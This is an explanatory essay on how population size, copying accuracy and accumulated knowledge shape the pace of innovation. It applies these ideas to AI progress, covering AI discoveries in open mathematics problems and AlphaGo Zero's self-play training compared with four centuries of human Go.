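Tasmania is only one case. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools and more complicated tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but only about 5.5 times as many kinds of tools. There were also exceptions to the pattern, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tools, fewer than Tikopia had with 1,500 people. Ten societies are a small sample, and Hawaii is so much larger than the rest that it strongly influences the result.

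In laboratories, researchers can change the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. Derex and colleagues (2013) showed people how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, then had them play in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The larger groups forgot less, improved their designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills. Caldwell and Millen (2010) found no such benefit when people made paper aeroplanes. This does not necessarily contradict Henrich. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) points out that his model applies to skills that are too difficult to work out alone. The experiments show that the mechanism can operate, but a group of 16 playing a game for an hour provides little evidence about thousands of people over thousands of years.

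### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed the theory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, arguing that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and do not seek out the best expert. In their simulations, population size no longer mattered when people copied only their parents or copied whatever the majority did. They also cited several studies of traditional societies that had found no significant link between population size and the complexity of tools. A companion paper, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues' *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016), focuses on the evidence.

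Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best expert in a proportion p of cases and their parents in the rest, the equation becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

The threshold N* is the same for any p above zero. The critics' result is the special case where p is exactly zero and nobody ever learns from a more skilled outsider. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence against that assumption. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, children first learn from their parents but later also learn from great hunters. As long as p is above zero, its value affects how fast a skill grows or declines, but not which of the two happens. If only one lesson in ten comes from an expert, the skill changes at a tenth of the speed.

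Their answer to the negative studies is less satisfying. They say that what matters is how many people share knowledge, so a census of one tribe is no guide if the tribe has close contact with its neighbours. That is reasonable, but a theory becomes very hard to refute if its supporters can blame each negative result on unmeasured contact. Kline and Boyd at least recorded how much contact each island had with others. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Read, another critic, pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies. Population size probably matters for difficult skills, but it explains only part of the difference between societies.

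### How people share what they know

According to the collective-brain hypothesis, the number of new ideas depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their knowledge differs. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that new ideas come mostly from lucky mistakes, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and only rarely from a lone genius.

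More contact between people can sometimes slow the accumulation of knowledge. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (Cantor, Chimento and colleagues, 2021) simulated groups of 64, 144 and 324 people who had to develop two separate lines of products and then combine them. Larger groups needed about 40 per cent less time. But groups in which everyone knew everyone else were about 65 per cent slower than groups with fewer connections, because the first success spread to everybody before anyone had developed the alternative. No pattern of connections was best in all conditions. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019) found a similar trade-off. People in densely connected groups became very good at a few skills, while sparsely connected groups kept a wider variety of skills but did each one less well.

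Copying can also stop progress. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations in which people weighed how well an option worked against how many others had chosen it. When popularity counted for too much, small improvements failed to spread because hardly anyone used them at first. The population stayed at one level for a long time, then jumped when a much better option appeared. Long standstills in the archaeological record therefore don't necessarily mean that people had stopped inventing.

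Some researchers expect population to have a much larger effect than Henrich's formula gives. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, the number of tools grows with the square of the population, or with its fourth power for tools that combine earlier ones. One population of 2,000 would then have twice as many ordinary tools as two isolated populations of 1,000 have between them, and eight times as many combined ones. The increase in the Oceanic toolkits is far smaller than this, only 5.5-fold for 250 times as many people. Still, the example of the divided population illustrates what early people may have lost by living in small, scattered bands.

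### Why growth sped up

If more people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, growth should speed up by itself. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) worked this out in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once it exists. He also assumed that before modern times better technology led to larger populations and left each person about as poor as before. The growth rate of the population P is then proportional to its size:

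(1/P) · dP/dt = kP

where k is a constant. Going from P to 2P takes 1/(2kP) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before it.

According to the estimates Kremer used, the world's population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. On average, it doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, every 750 years between AD 1 and 1800, and every 50 years between 1900 and 1990. This acceleration ended in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. Kremer attributed the slowdown to people having fewer children once they become rich enough.

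These figures are not very strong evidence, because the early ones are largely guesses about population density. Kremer therefore also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. He expected the largest to have had the most inventors and so the fastest progress. In 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03, which matches that order. Tasmania fits less well, because its 4,000 people amounted to about 0.06 per square kilometre, twice Australia's density, though much of Australia is desert. The regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

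Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe the same feedback between population and technology. They think it roughly fits the period since the ice age but call the tens of thousands of years before that a great puzzle. People then had large brains and could learn from each other, yet neither their numbers nor their technology grew rapidly.

The economist Robin Hanson described the acceleration differently. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modeled estimates of total world output over two million years as a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. He estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 909 years under farming, and, depending on the version of the model, every 6 to 15 years under industry. In Kremer's account the growth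 rate rises continuously, whereas in Hanson's it stays constant for a long period and then jumps. The early data are too poor to settle which is right. Both accounts probably exaggerate the acceleration somewhat, because the early growth rates cover much longer intervals than the recent ones.

### Writing and printing

More accurate copying can help preserve skills even more than a larger population can. In Henrich's formula, a skill with α/β of 14 survives only in a population of at least about 675,000. If written instructions halve α, the typical learner's loss, and β stays the same, 616 people are enough. Writing also lets people learn from someone who lives far away or died centuries ago, which has the same effect as a larger population.

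People had been writing for about 5,000 years before industry took off, but few could read, and scribes copied books by hand, slowly and with mistakes. After Gutenberg introduced his press in Mainz around 1450, the price of books fell by about two-thirds in 50 years. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) found that European cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the following century than similar cities without one. Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow. Dittmar tried to rule this out by using each city's distance from Mainz, since presses spread outward from there, and still found a large effect.

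Printing can't be the whole explanation either. According to Grace, the Chinese had printed with woodblocks since about AD 200, yet China was not the first country to industrialize. Mass education seems to have been partly a result of the acceleration. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn mainly by watching adults, and that compulsory schooling arose in response to the Industrial Revolution.

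### Ideas are getting harder to find

Kremer's assumption that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea no longer seems to hold. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate of a technology or an economy by the number of researchers working on it. For the United States as a whole, this measure of research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. The number of researchers, adjusted for what they cost, had risen by a factor of 23, so growth had slowed by a bit less than half. The chip industry kept progress steady only by hiring more researchers, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

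One reason may be that people have more to learn before they can add to what is known. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, points out that British pupils learn mathematics in roughly the order in which people discovered it. They learn arithmetic, which the Babylonians knew by about 2000 BC, at ages 5 to 7, and calculus, which dates from the 1680s, at 16 to 18. Even master's students learn almost no mathematics discovered after 1900. He also cites a study of Nobel prizewinners and notable inventors in which the age of peak achievement rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, mainly because they trained for longer.

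Mesoudi added this to Henrich's model by making the loss in copying grow with the amount there is to learn. Skill then stops rising at

z = (β/a)(0.577 + ln N)

where a is the loss for each unit of skill. Raising the population from a thousand to a million lifts this ceiling by only 92 per cent. But the ceiling applies to what one person can master. Societies get around it by dividing up the work. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' example, a small town may have one doctor who has to know a little of everything, while a doctor in New York can specialise in a small part of the kidney system. Specialists then have to understand each other well enough to work together, which becomes harder as their fields grow apart.

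Despite these obstacles, knowledge has grown enormously in the past few centuries. The number of scientific papers has typically doubled every 10 to 15 years, according to Mesoudi, though a paper is a poor unit of knowledge. Human progress was slow mainly before the industrial era, but the 250 years of industry make up less than 0.1 per cent of the history of *Homo sapiens*. AI's time horizon has doubled every 3 to 7 months. That is at least 380,000 times as fast as world output grew in Hanson's hunting period, but only about 25 to 60 times as fast as it grew under industry, if output doubles every 15 years. Output and time horizons measure very different things, so neither ratio means much by itself. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the choice of human period rather than from anything about AI.

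## Learning from knowledge that people had already produced

One proposed explanation for the rapid rise of AI is that language models were mostly catching up with what people had already discovered and written down.

### The catch-up argument

Discovering something can take much longer than learning it afterwards. By about 250 BC Archimedes could calculate the area of a segment of a parabola, but nobody had a general method for such problems until Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century. A student today learns it in about a year, because the student doesn't have to repeat the failures of the mathematicians of those 1,900 years, not because the student is cleverer.

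If each attempt at a discovery has a chance p of succeeding, making k discoveries takes k/p attempts on average, while learning them from a book takes only k lessons. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, someone needs about 5,000 attempts to make 100 discoveries but only 100 lessons to learn them. The real difference is probably much larger, because an attempt can take years.

The essay *Limits to Learning* compares imitation to a higher gear. A learner who copies what others have worked out progresses quickly, but has to go back to trial and error when there is nothing left to copy. Generations of Romans, who were no less intelligent than we are, used their clumsy numerals without inventing anything like the Hindu-Arabic ones, which children now learn in their first years at school.

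Language models train on the results of all this trial and error. Their training text contains proofs, manuals and working programs, but few of the failed attempts behind them. Teachers and writers have also spent centuries making knowledge easier to learn, for instance with better notation, and neural networks probably benefit from some of this. If models gain most of their abilities from existing knowledge, their rate of improvement is weak evidence of how fast they could have made the discoveries themselves.

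Economies can catch up in a similar way. Britain needed about 58 years from 1780 to double its output per person, while South Korea, which could adopt existing technology, needed about 11 years from 1966. Growth tends to slow once a country has caught up. Japan's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year in the 1960s but has grown by only about 1 per cent a year since the early 1990s, though a financial crash and an ageing population also slowed its growth.

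The catch-up argument explains why AI has developed faster than human culture, but not why a model trains faster than a child grows up. Children also learn what earlier generations found out, yet they need about 20 years, even though they learn from far less material. A person who took in 50,000 words a day would need about 400,000 years to get through 10 trillion tokens. Computing power lets models process that much text in months.

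The argument also doesn't explain why capabilities rose when they did. Most of the books and web pages existed before 2020, and GPT-4 presumably learned from much the same written record as Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon is more than 270 times as long. Something else must have changed, such as computing power or the way developers train models. Similarly, many poor countries had access to existing technology in 1966, but few grew like South Korea.

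Time horizons can't show how much of the rise is catching up, since they only cover tasks that people can do.

### Language models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models let people use information that other people have gathered, as writing, print and libraries do. They think it is a mistake to see these models as intelligent agents. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, defines a cultural technology on his website (signed CRS, 2025) as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. He considers language models a new form of information retrieval.

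Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a manufacturer can respond to a price rise without knowing its cause. A model likewise condenses a vast amount of text, with some loss of detail, and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. People can observe a changing world, form new beliefs about it and revise them. Farrell and colleagues think that models can't do this and that more data and computing power won't change that. They expect models to be least accurate in situations that are new or rare in the training data.

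If they are right, a model's abilities come largely from knowledge people had already produced, as the catch-up argument claims. Their view still allows for discoveries, since they expect that models could help scientists by revealing connections between fields that no single person could see. They also wrote before most of the evidence on discoveries appeared. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and that is hard to describe as summarising text. Farrell and Shalizi kept to their position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about that, but whether a system has its own motives is a separate question from whether it can discover something new.

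### Imitation and innovation

Gopnik, a psychologist, had already tested the difference between copying and inventing. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children, adults and language models to choose an object for a job when the usual tool was missing. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is often used with a compass but is no help in drawing a circle, while the teapot has a round base to trace. In a separate imitation task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass.

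People chose the associated object 84.9 per cent of the time and GPT-4 83.3 per cent. On the innovation task, adults were right 95.7 per cent of the time, children 85.2 per cent and GPT-4 75.9 per cent. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough to invent new uses for tools.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, disagreed. They pointed out that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, which could not have appeared in the training data, and added another misleading option to each. In a second experiment, with 296 people, they tried a version with nine options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies. A random guess would be right 33 per cent of the time with three options, 25 per cent with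 four and 11 per cent with nine.

| | Yiu and colleagues, 3 options | Gjerde and colleagues, 4 options | Gjerde and colleagues, 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7 | 88.2 | 79.1 |
| Children | 85.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each option first | not tested | 86.0 | not tested |

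When GPT-4o had to assess each object before choosing, its score did not differ significantly from adults' scores. GPT-3.5 almost never identified a swimming cap as something that could carry water, while GPT-4o always did. Neither model identified a ruler as something that could cut a cucumber into cubes, though 80 per cent of people did. Perhaps recognising this takes experience of handling rulers and cucumbers. Choosing an object from a list is also much easier than thinking of one unaided.

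Scientific discovery usually requires experiments as well. Psychologists study this with a machine that switches on when someone puts the right objects on it. Children sometimes work out the rule better than adults, because adults tend to assume that any one of the right objects is enough, even when the machine needs several at once. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier tests found that language models share the adults' bias rather than exploring with an open mind as young children do.

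In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik also worked on, adults and models chose their own tests on a version with four objects. They had to identify both the right objects and the rule from 32 possible answers. A test that reduces the possibilities from N₁ to N₂ yields log₂(N₁/N₂) bits of information. Going from 32 to one therefore takes five bits, which five tests provide if each rules out half of the remaining answers.

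When the machine needed only one right object, whichever it was, 48 of 51 adults found the full answer, and GPT-5 found it in all 24 of its trials. When the machine needed all the right objects together, 34 of 51 adults (67 per cent) succeeded, compared with 22 of 24 trials (92 per cent) for GPT-5. Its successful trials took about 10 tests on average, slightly fewer than the adults' 11. The other five models did worse than the average adult on this harder rule, and one solved it only once.

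Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers. But they define the best as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. On tests like these, newer models have closed most or all of the gap with the average adult. Neither follow-up study included children, so the original claim that children can do things models can't hasn't been tested on these models.

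### The predicted slowdown

Some writers on AI forecasting call the knowledge that a new system can absorb a "culture overhang", meaning a supply that built up before anything could use it. If AI has mostly been drawing on this supply, its progress should be fast until it reaches the limits of human knowledge and has made the easiest discoveries just beyond them. Progress should then slow, and people might find it surprisingly easy to keep up.

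The size of the overhang depends on the quality of the knowledge, not just the amount of data. If people in 1500 had recorded everything they did, an AI trained on the records would have had plenty of data but still practised the medicine of 1500. To go beyond what people already know, a system needs new information. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) give the example of the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics. An algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the experiment would have had no way to predict its result. Systems can produce new data by trying things out, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that they often settle into the same few actions and stop learning.

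There are also good reasons to doubt that progress will slow. Researchers regularly go beyond what they learned, and a system that knows every field may find combinations of ideas that specialists miss. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, learned from protein shapes that people had measured, yet it predicts the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any person can. Some game-playing programs have surpassed the best human players without learning from any human examples.

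An overhang could also make progress more sudden. A weak learner might read every book on a subject without being able to tell good ideas from bad ones. With slightly better judgment, it could get far more out of the same books, and what it learned would help it judge the next ones. Small improvements in learning ability would then lead to large jumps in capability.

### Solving open problems in mathematics

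Mathematics is the best test so far, because everyone can agree that a problem was unsolved and a computer can check the solution. Many tests draw on the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed before his death in 1996.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers that solved them, which is information retrieval, as Shalizi's view would suggest. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of a solution.

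Real solutions followed within three months. The mathematician Terence Tao dates the first one that an AI found on its own to 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). At that time only 1 to 2 per cent of attempts succeeded, mostly on easier problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that a week later people adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture. Quanta Magazine, apparently describing the same proof, says that it used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The proof therefore combined existing knowledge in a new way, as most human discoveries do.

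To find out how common such successes are, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. He picked them for their difficulty and mathematical interest (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only a collection of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

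*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5. It succeeded in all 10 of its attempts at two of these and in 4 of its 10 attempts at the other three. The effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, although each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. Failed attempts make discovering a proof far more expensive than reading a finished one, even for AI.

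Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so Astra couldn't have retrieved them. It can go beyond what people know, but in September it rarely did so on hard problems. The Lean requirement may have lowered the score. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

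### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to published results. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

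Some of the claims are very large. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, is that all the zeros that matter of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) have a real part of exactly one half. One manuscript claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8. This result would fall well short of proving the hypothesis but go far beyond anything mathematicians had managed.

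The checks are incomplete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. An OpenAI representative said that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

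If each group has one main result, 42 per cent would be about 156 results. So even if all the other proofs were wrong, the model would probably still have solved far more open problems than any mathematician does in a lifetime. But Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses the original problem, or whether the answer is worth caring about. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

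The manuscripts also add less to human knowledge if people can't understand them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a more independent view of the progress. By 29 October, 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release. This count includes solutions by people. It also isn't comparable with Astra's score of 2, because OpenAI didn't have to stay within a $300 budget. But Bloom chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI would solve, so OpenAI could not have picked them to suit its model.

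*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) makes the even larger claim that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the help of the company's internal Claude models. A forum post is weak evidence for a claim this large, and mathematicians normally take months or years to accept such a proof.

### The pace beyond the frontier

The predicted slowdown has not appeared in mathematics. AI first solved an Erdős problem independently in January, and by October there were claims that it had solved hundreds. Bloom's website listed 565 solved Erdős problems in September, including some solved by AI, an average of about six a year since the 1930s. People and AI together then solved 17 of his hardest problems in about three months. For most of those 90 years, though, very few mathematicians worked on any given problem.

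Some of this speed may be temporary. When Astra's first ten solutions appeared in August, other models could also solve at least some of the problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, remarks that often the only obstacle had been that nobody had asked. A backlog of problems within reach of existing models would produce a burst of results and then a slower stream, much as the culture-overhang argument predicts for easy discoveries. If the backlog were the main cause, Bloom's selection should have been among the last problems solved, but a quarter of it had solutions by the end of October. Distinguishing a burst from a lasting pace will take at least another year of results.

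Mathematicians are also using AI more in their own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Future discoveries will therefore often be joint work, making it harder to measure how fast AI advances on its own.

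Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a model can make thousands of attempts without physical experiments and quickly learn whether a proof works. A new drug has to go through years of trials, and a physicist may have to build an instrument before there is any data. If AI has to wait for the same trials and instruments as people do, the slowdown may still come in those fields, however quickly models solve problems that need only thought.

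## Go: a game that people and machines both learned

Language models are first trained on human text, so it is hard to tell how fast they would have learned without it. The board game Go allows a clearer comparison. People have played it for more than 1,400 years, and in 2017 a program became better than any human player without studying any human games.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds it, and the player who encloses more of the board wins. The rules are simple, but the first seven moves alone can be played in more than 94 quadrillion different ways, so nobody can find the best move by checking every possibility.

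### Four centuries of openings

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) traces how human play changed across 118,348 professional games from 1600 to 2024, excluding any game that involved a modern AI program. It focuses on the first two stones, one from each player, because they largely determine what kind of game follows.

He measured variety with Shannon diversity:

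D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. The result is the effective number of openings. Two equally common openings give 2, but if one accounts for 90 per cent of games and the other for 10 per cent, the result is only 1.4. Players used 256 openings over the four centuries, but 8 of them account for 90 per cent of the games, and the effective number is about 11. Far more games survive from recent years than from earlier ones, so Beheim compared periods by repeatedly drawing 100 games from each.

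In feudal Japan, a few openings dominated for more than two centuries. Variety grew sharply after 1868, when the country industrialised and more people took up the game, and in the early 1930s young professionals tried radically new ideas. Nearly all of these experiments had vanished by the early 1990s. Beheim compares the losses after the Second World War to a mass extinction, but the rules had changed too. From the early 1950s, the second player regularly received extra points to offset the disadvantage of moving second, and this changed which openings made sense. Variety recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, then fell to its lowest level in 2012.

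Sometimes one expert's opinion was enough to make professionals abandon a move. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had been gaining popularity and had a respectable record of wins. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards.

Variety was greatest with a moderate number of players. It peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as today, and was lowest when the population was largest. Beheim also found that players once formed many small communities but now form a few large ones. This fits the simulations by Cantor and colleagues, in which ideas that spread to everyone too early crowded out the alternatives. But the number of players grew during the same decades that the internet and game databases arrived, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Less variety also doesn't mean worse play,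 since players may have been dropping bad openings.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first trained on the moves of human experts. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and the rules of the game.

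AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position as input. It outputs a probability p for every possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win, but both are meaningless at first.

Before each move in training, the program looked ahead 1,600 times. Each time it followed a line of play until it reached a position it hadn't examined yet, which the network then evaluated. At every step along the way, the program chose the move with the highest value of

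Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the program has found after that move. P is the network's original probability for the move, N is how often the program has tried it, T is the total number of tries in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. After 400 tries, an untried move with a P of 0.02 has a bonus of 0.4c, while a move with a P of 0.4 that the program has tried 99 times has a bonus of only 0.08c. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising moves but occasionally tests unlikely ones.

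The share of tries that each move received, π, is usually a better guide than p because it reflects what happened further ahead. The program used π to choose the moves for both sides and played until the game had a winner, recorded as z = 1 or −1. The training then adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

along with a small penalty for large weights. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is the same kind of error that developers use to pre-train language models, except that the target comes from the program's own search and not from human text. The network thus learned to predict immediately what the search had needed 1,600 tries to find. The next search started from better guesses and produced better targets. A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games.

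After 3 hours the program was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 3 days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. It had found many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and it came to prefer some previously unknown variations. But it took much longer to master "ladders", chases across the board that people learn early, so it didn't simply go through the human stages faster.

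DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days, over about 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a player who is d points ahead can expect to win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to Beheim, no person has had a rating above 3,900. A player at that level could expect to win only about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, though this estimate is rough because the program's rating comes mainly from games against other programs. Without the search, its network was rated only 3,055.

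### What human games were worth

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate people, using amateur games from an online server. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned without those games, overtook it within 24 hours of training.

The network trained to imitate human players was still better at predicting professionals' moves, matching them in 54 per cent of positions. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero matched them in 49 per cent, although it had never seen a human game.

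This experiment compared pure imitation with self-play, so it doesn't show whether human games would have been a useful starting point. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that, because it started with human games and then trained by the same self-play method. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games but lost 89–11 to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero. But engineers had also designed some of Master's inputs by hand, so the human games may not be why it lost.

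Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. This leaves out the research behind the training run, as do similar claims about language models. DeepMind had already built several versions of AlphaGo, and its search method dates from about 2006. Few people could devote their lives to Go before the late nineteenth century, and Japan's national Go institute was founded only in 1924, so much of the serious human effort took place within about a century.

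### Counting games instead of days

A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000. The table compares this career with AlphaGo Zero's training. The number of games after 36 hours is an estimate based on a steady pace of play.

| | Time | Games | Human careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 years | 146,000 | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, stronger than the version that beat Lee | 36 hours | 2.45 million | 17 |
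| AlphaGo Zero, end of the first run | 3 days | 4.9 million | 34 |
| AlphaGo Zero, end of the longer run | 40 days | 29 million | 199 |

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much less time than people do, but it needed many more games. Its first training run took three days, about 4,900 times shorter than a 40-year career, but only because it played 163,000 times as many games per day. Strong players don't need 40 years to reach the top. Someone who got there in 10 years at the same pace of 10 games a day would have played 36,500 games, and AlphaGo Zero's first run used 134 times as many. People also learn from teachers and books, and professionals usually discuss a game after they finish it, so they learn more from each one.

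Much of the program's speed came from playing many games at once. It took about 0.4 seconds per move, so a game of 200 moves lasted about 80 seconds. Playing 4.9 million games one after another would have taken more than 12 years. About 1,500 games must have been running at the same time.

Humanity has probably played many more games of Go than AlphaGo Zero did. If 100,000 people each play one game a week, they play 2.6 million games a year and pass AlphaGo Zero's 29 million in about 11 years. The program needed more games than any person does, but probably fewer than human culture used to reach a lower standard. One likely reason is that only the two players learned from most human games, whereas all of AlphaGo Zero's games could contribute to one network.

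### What people learned from the programs

After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes this as evidence of the limits of human creativity. But human players improved quickly once they could study the programs, without having to abandon most of what they knew.

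*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The researchers compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move preferred by KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any person. The quality of human moves hardly changed until 2016 and then rose sharply. Their method adjusts for each player's average level, so it would largely miss improvement that came from a new generation of players who were better from the start. Human Go may therefore have improved more before 2016 than the results suggest.

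The improvement seems to have begun when players could use the programs themselves. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play started to rise after a free program appeared in 2017. It levelled off in less than two years, about two percentage points higher, and younger players gained the most. The best evidence that the programs caused this is that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to them, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing a program's reasoning seemed to help players make better decisions.

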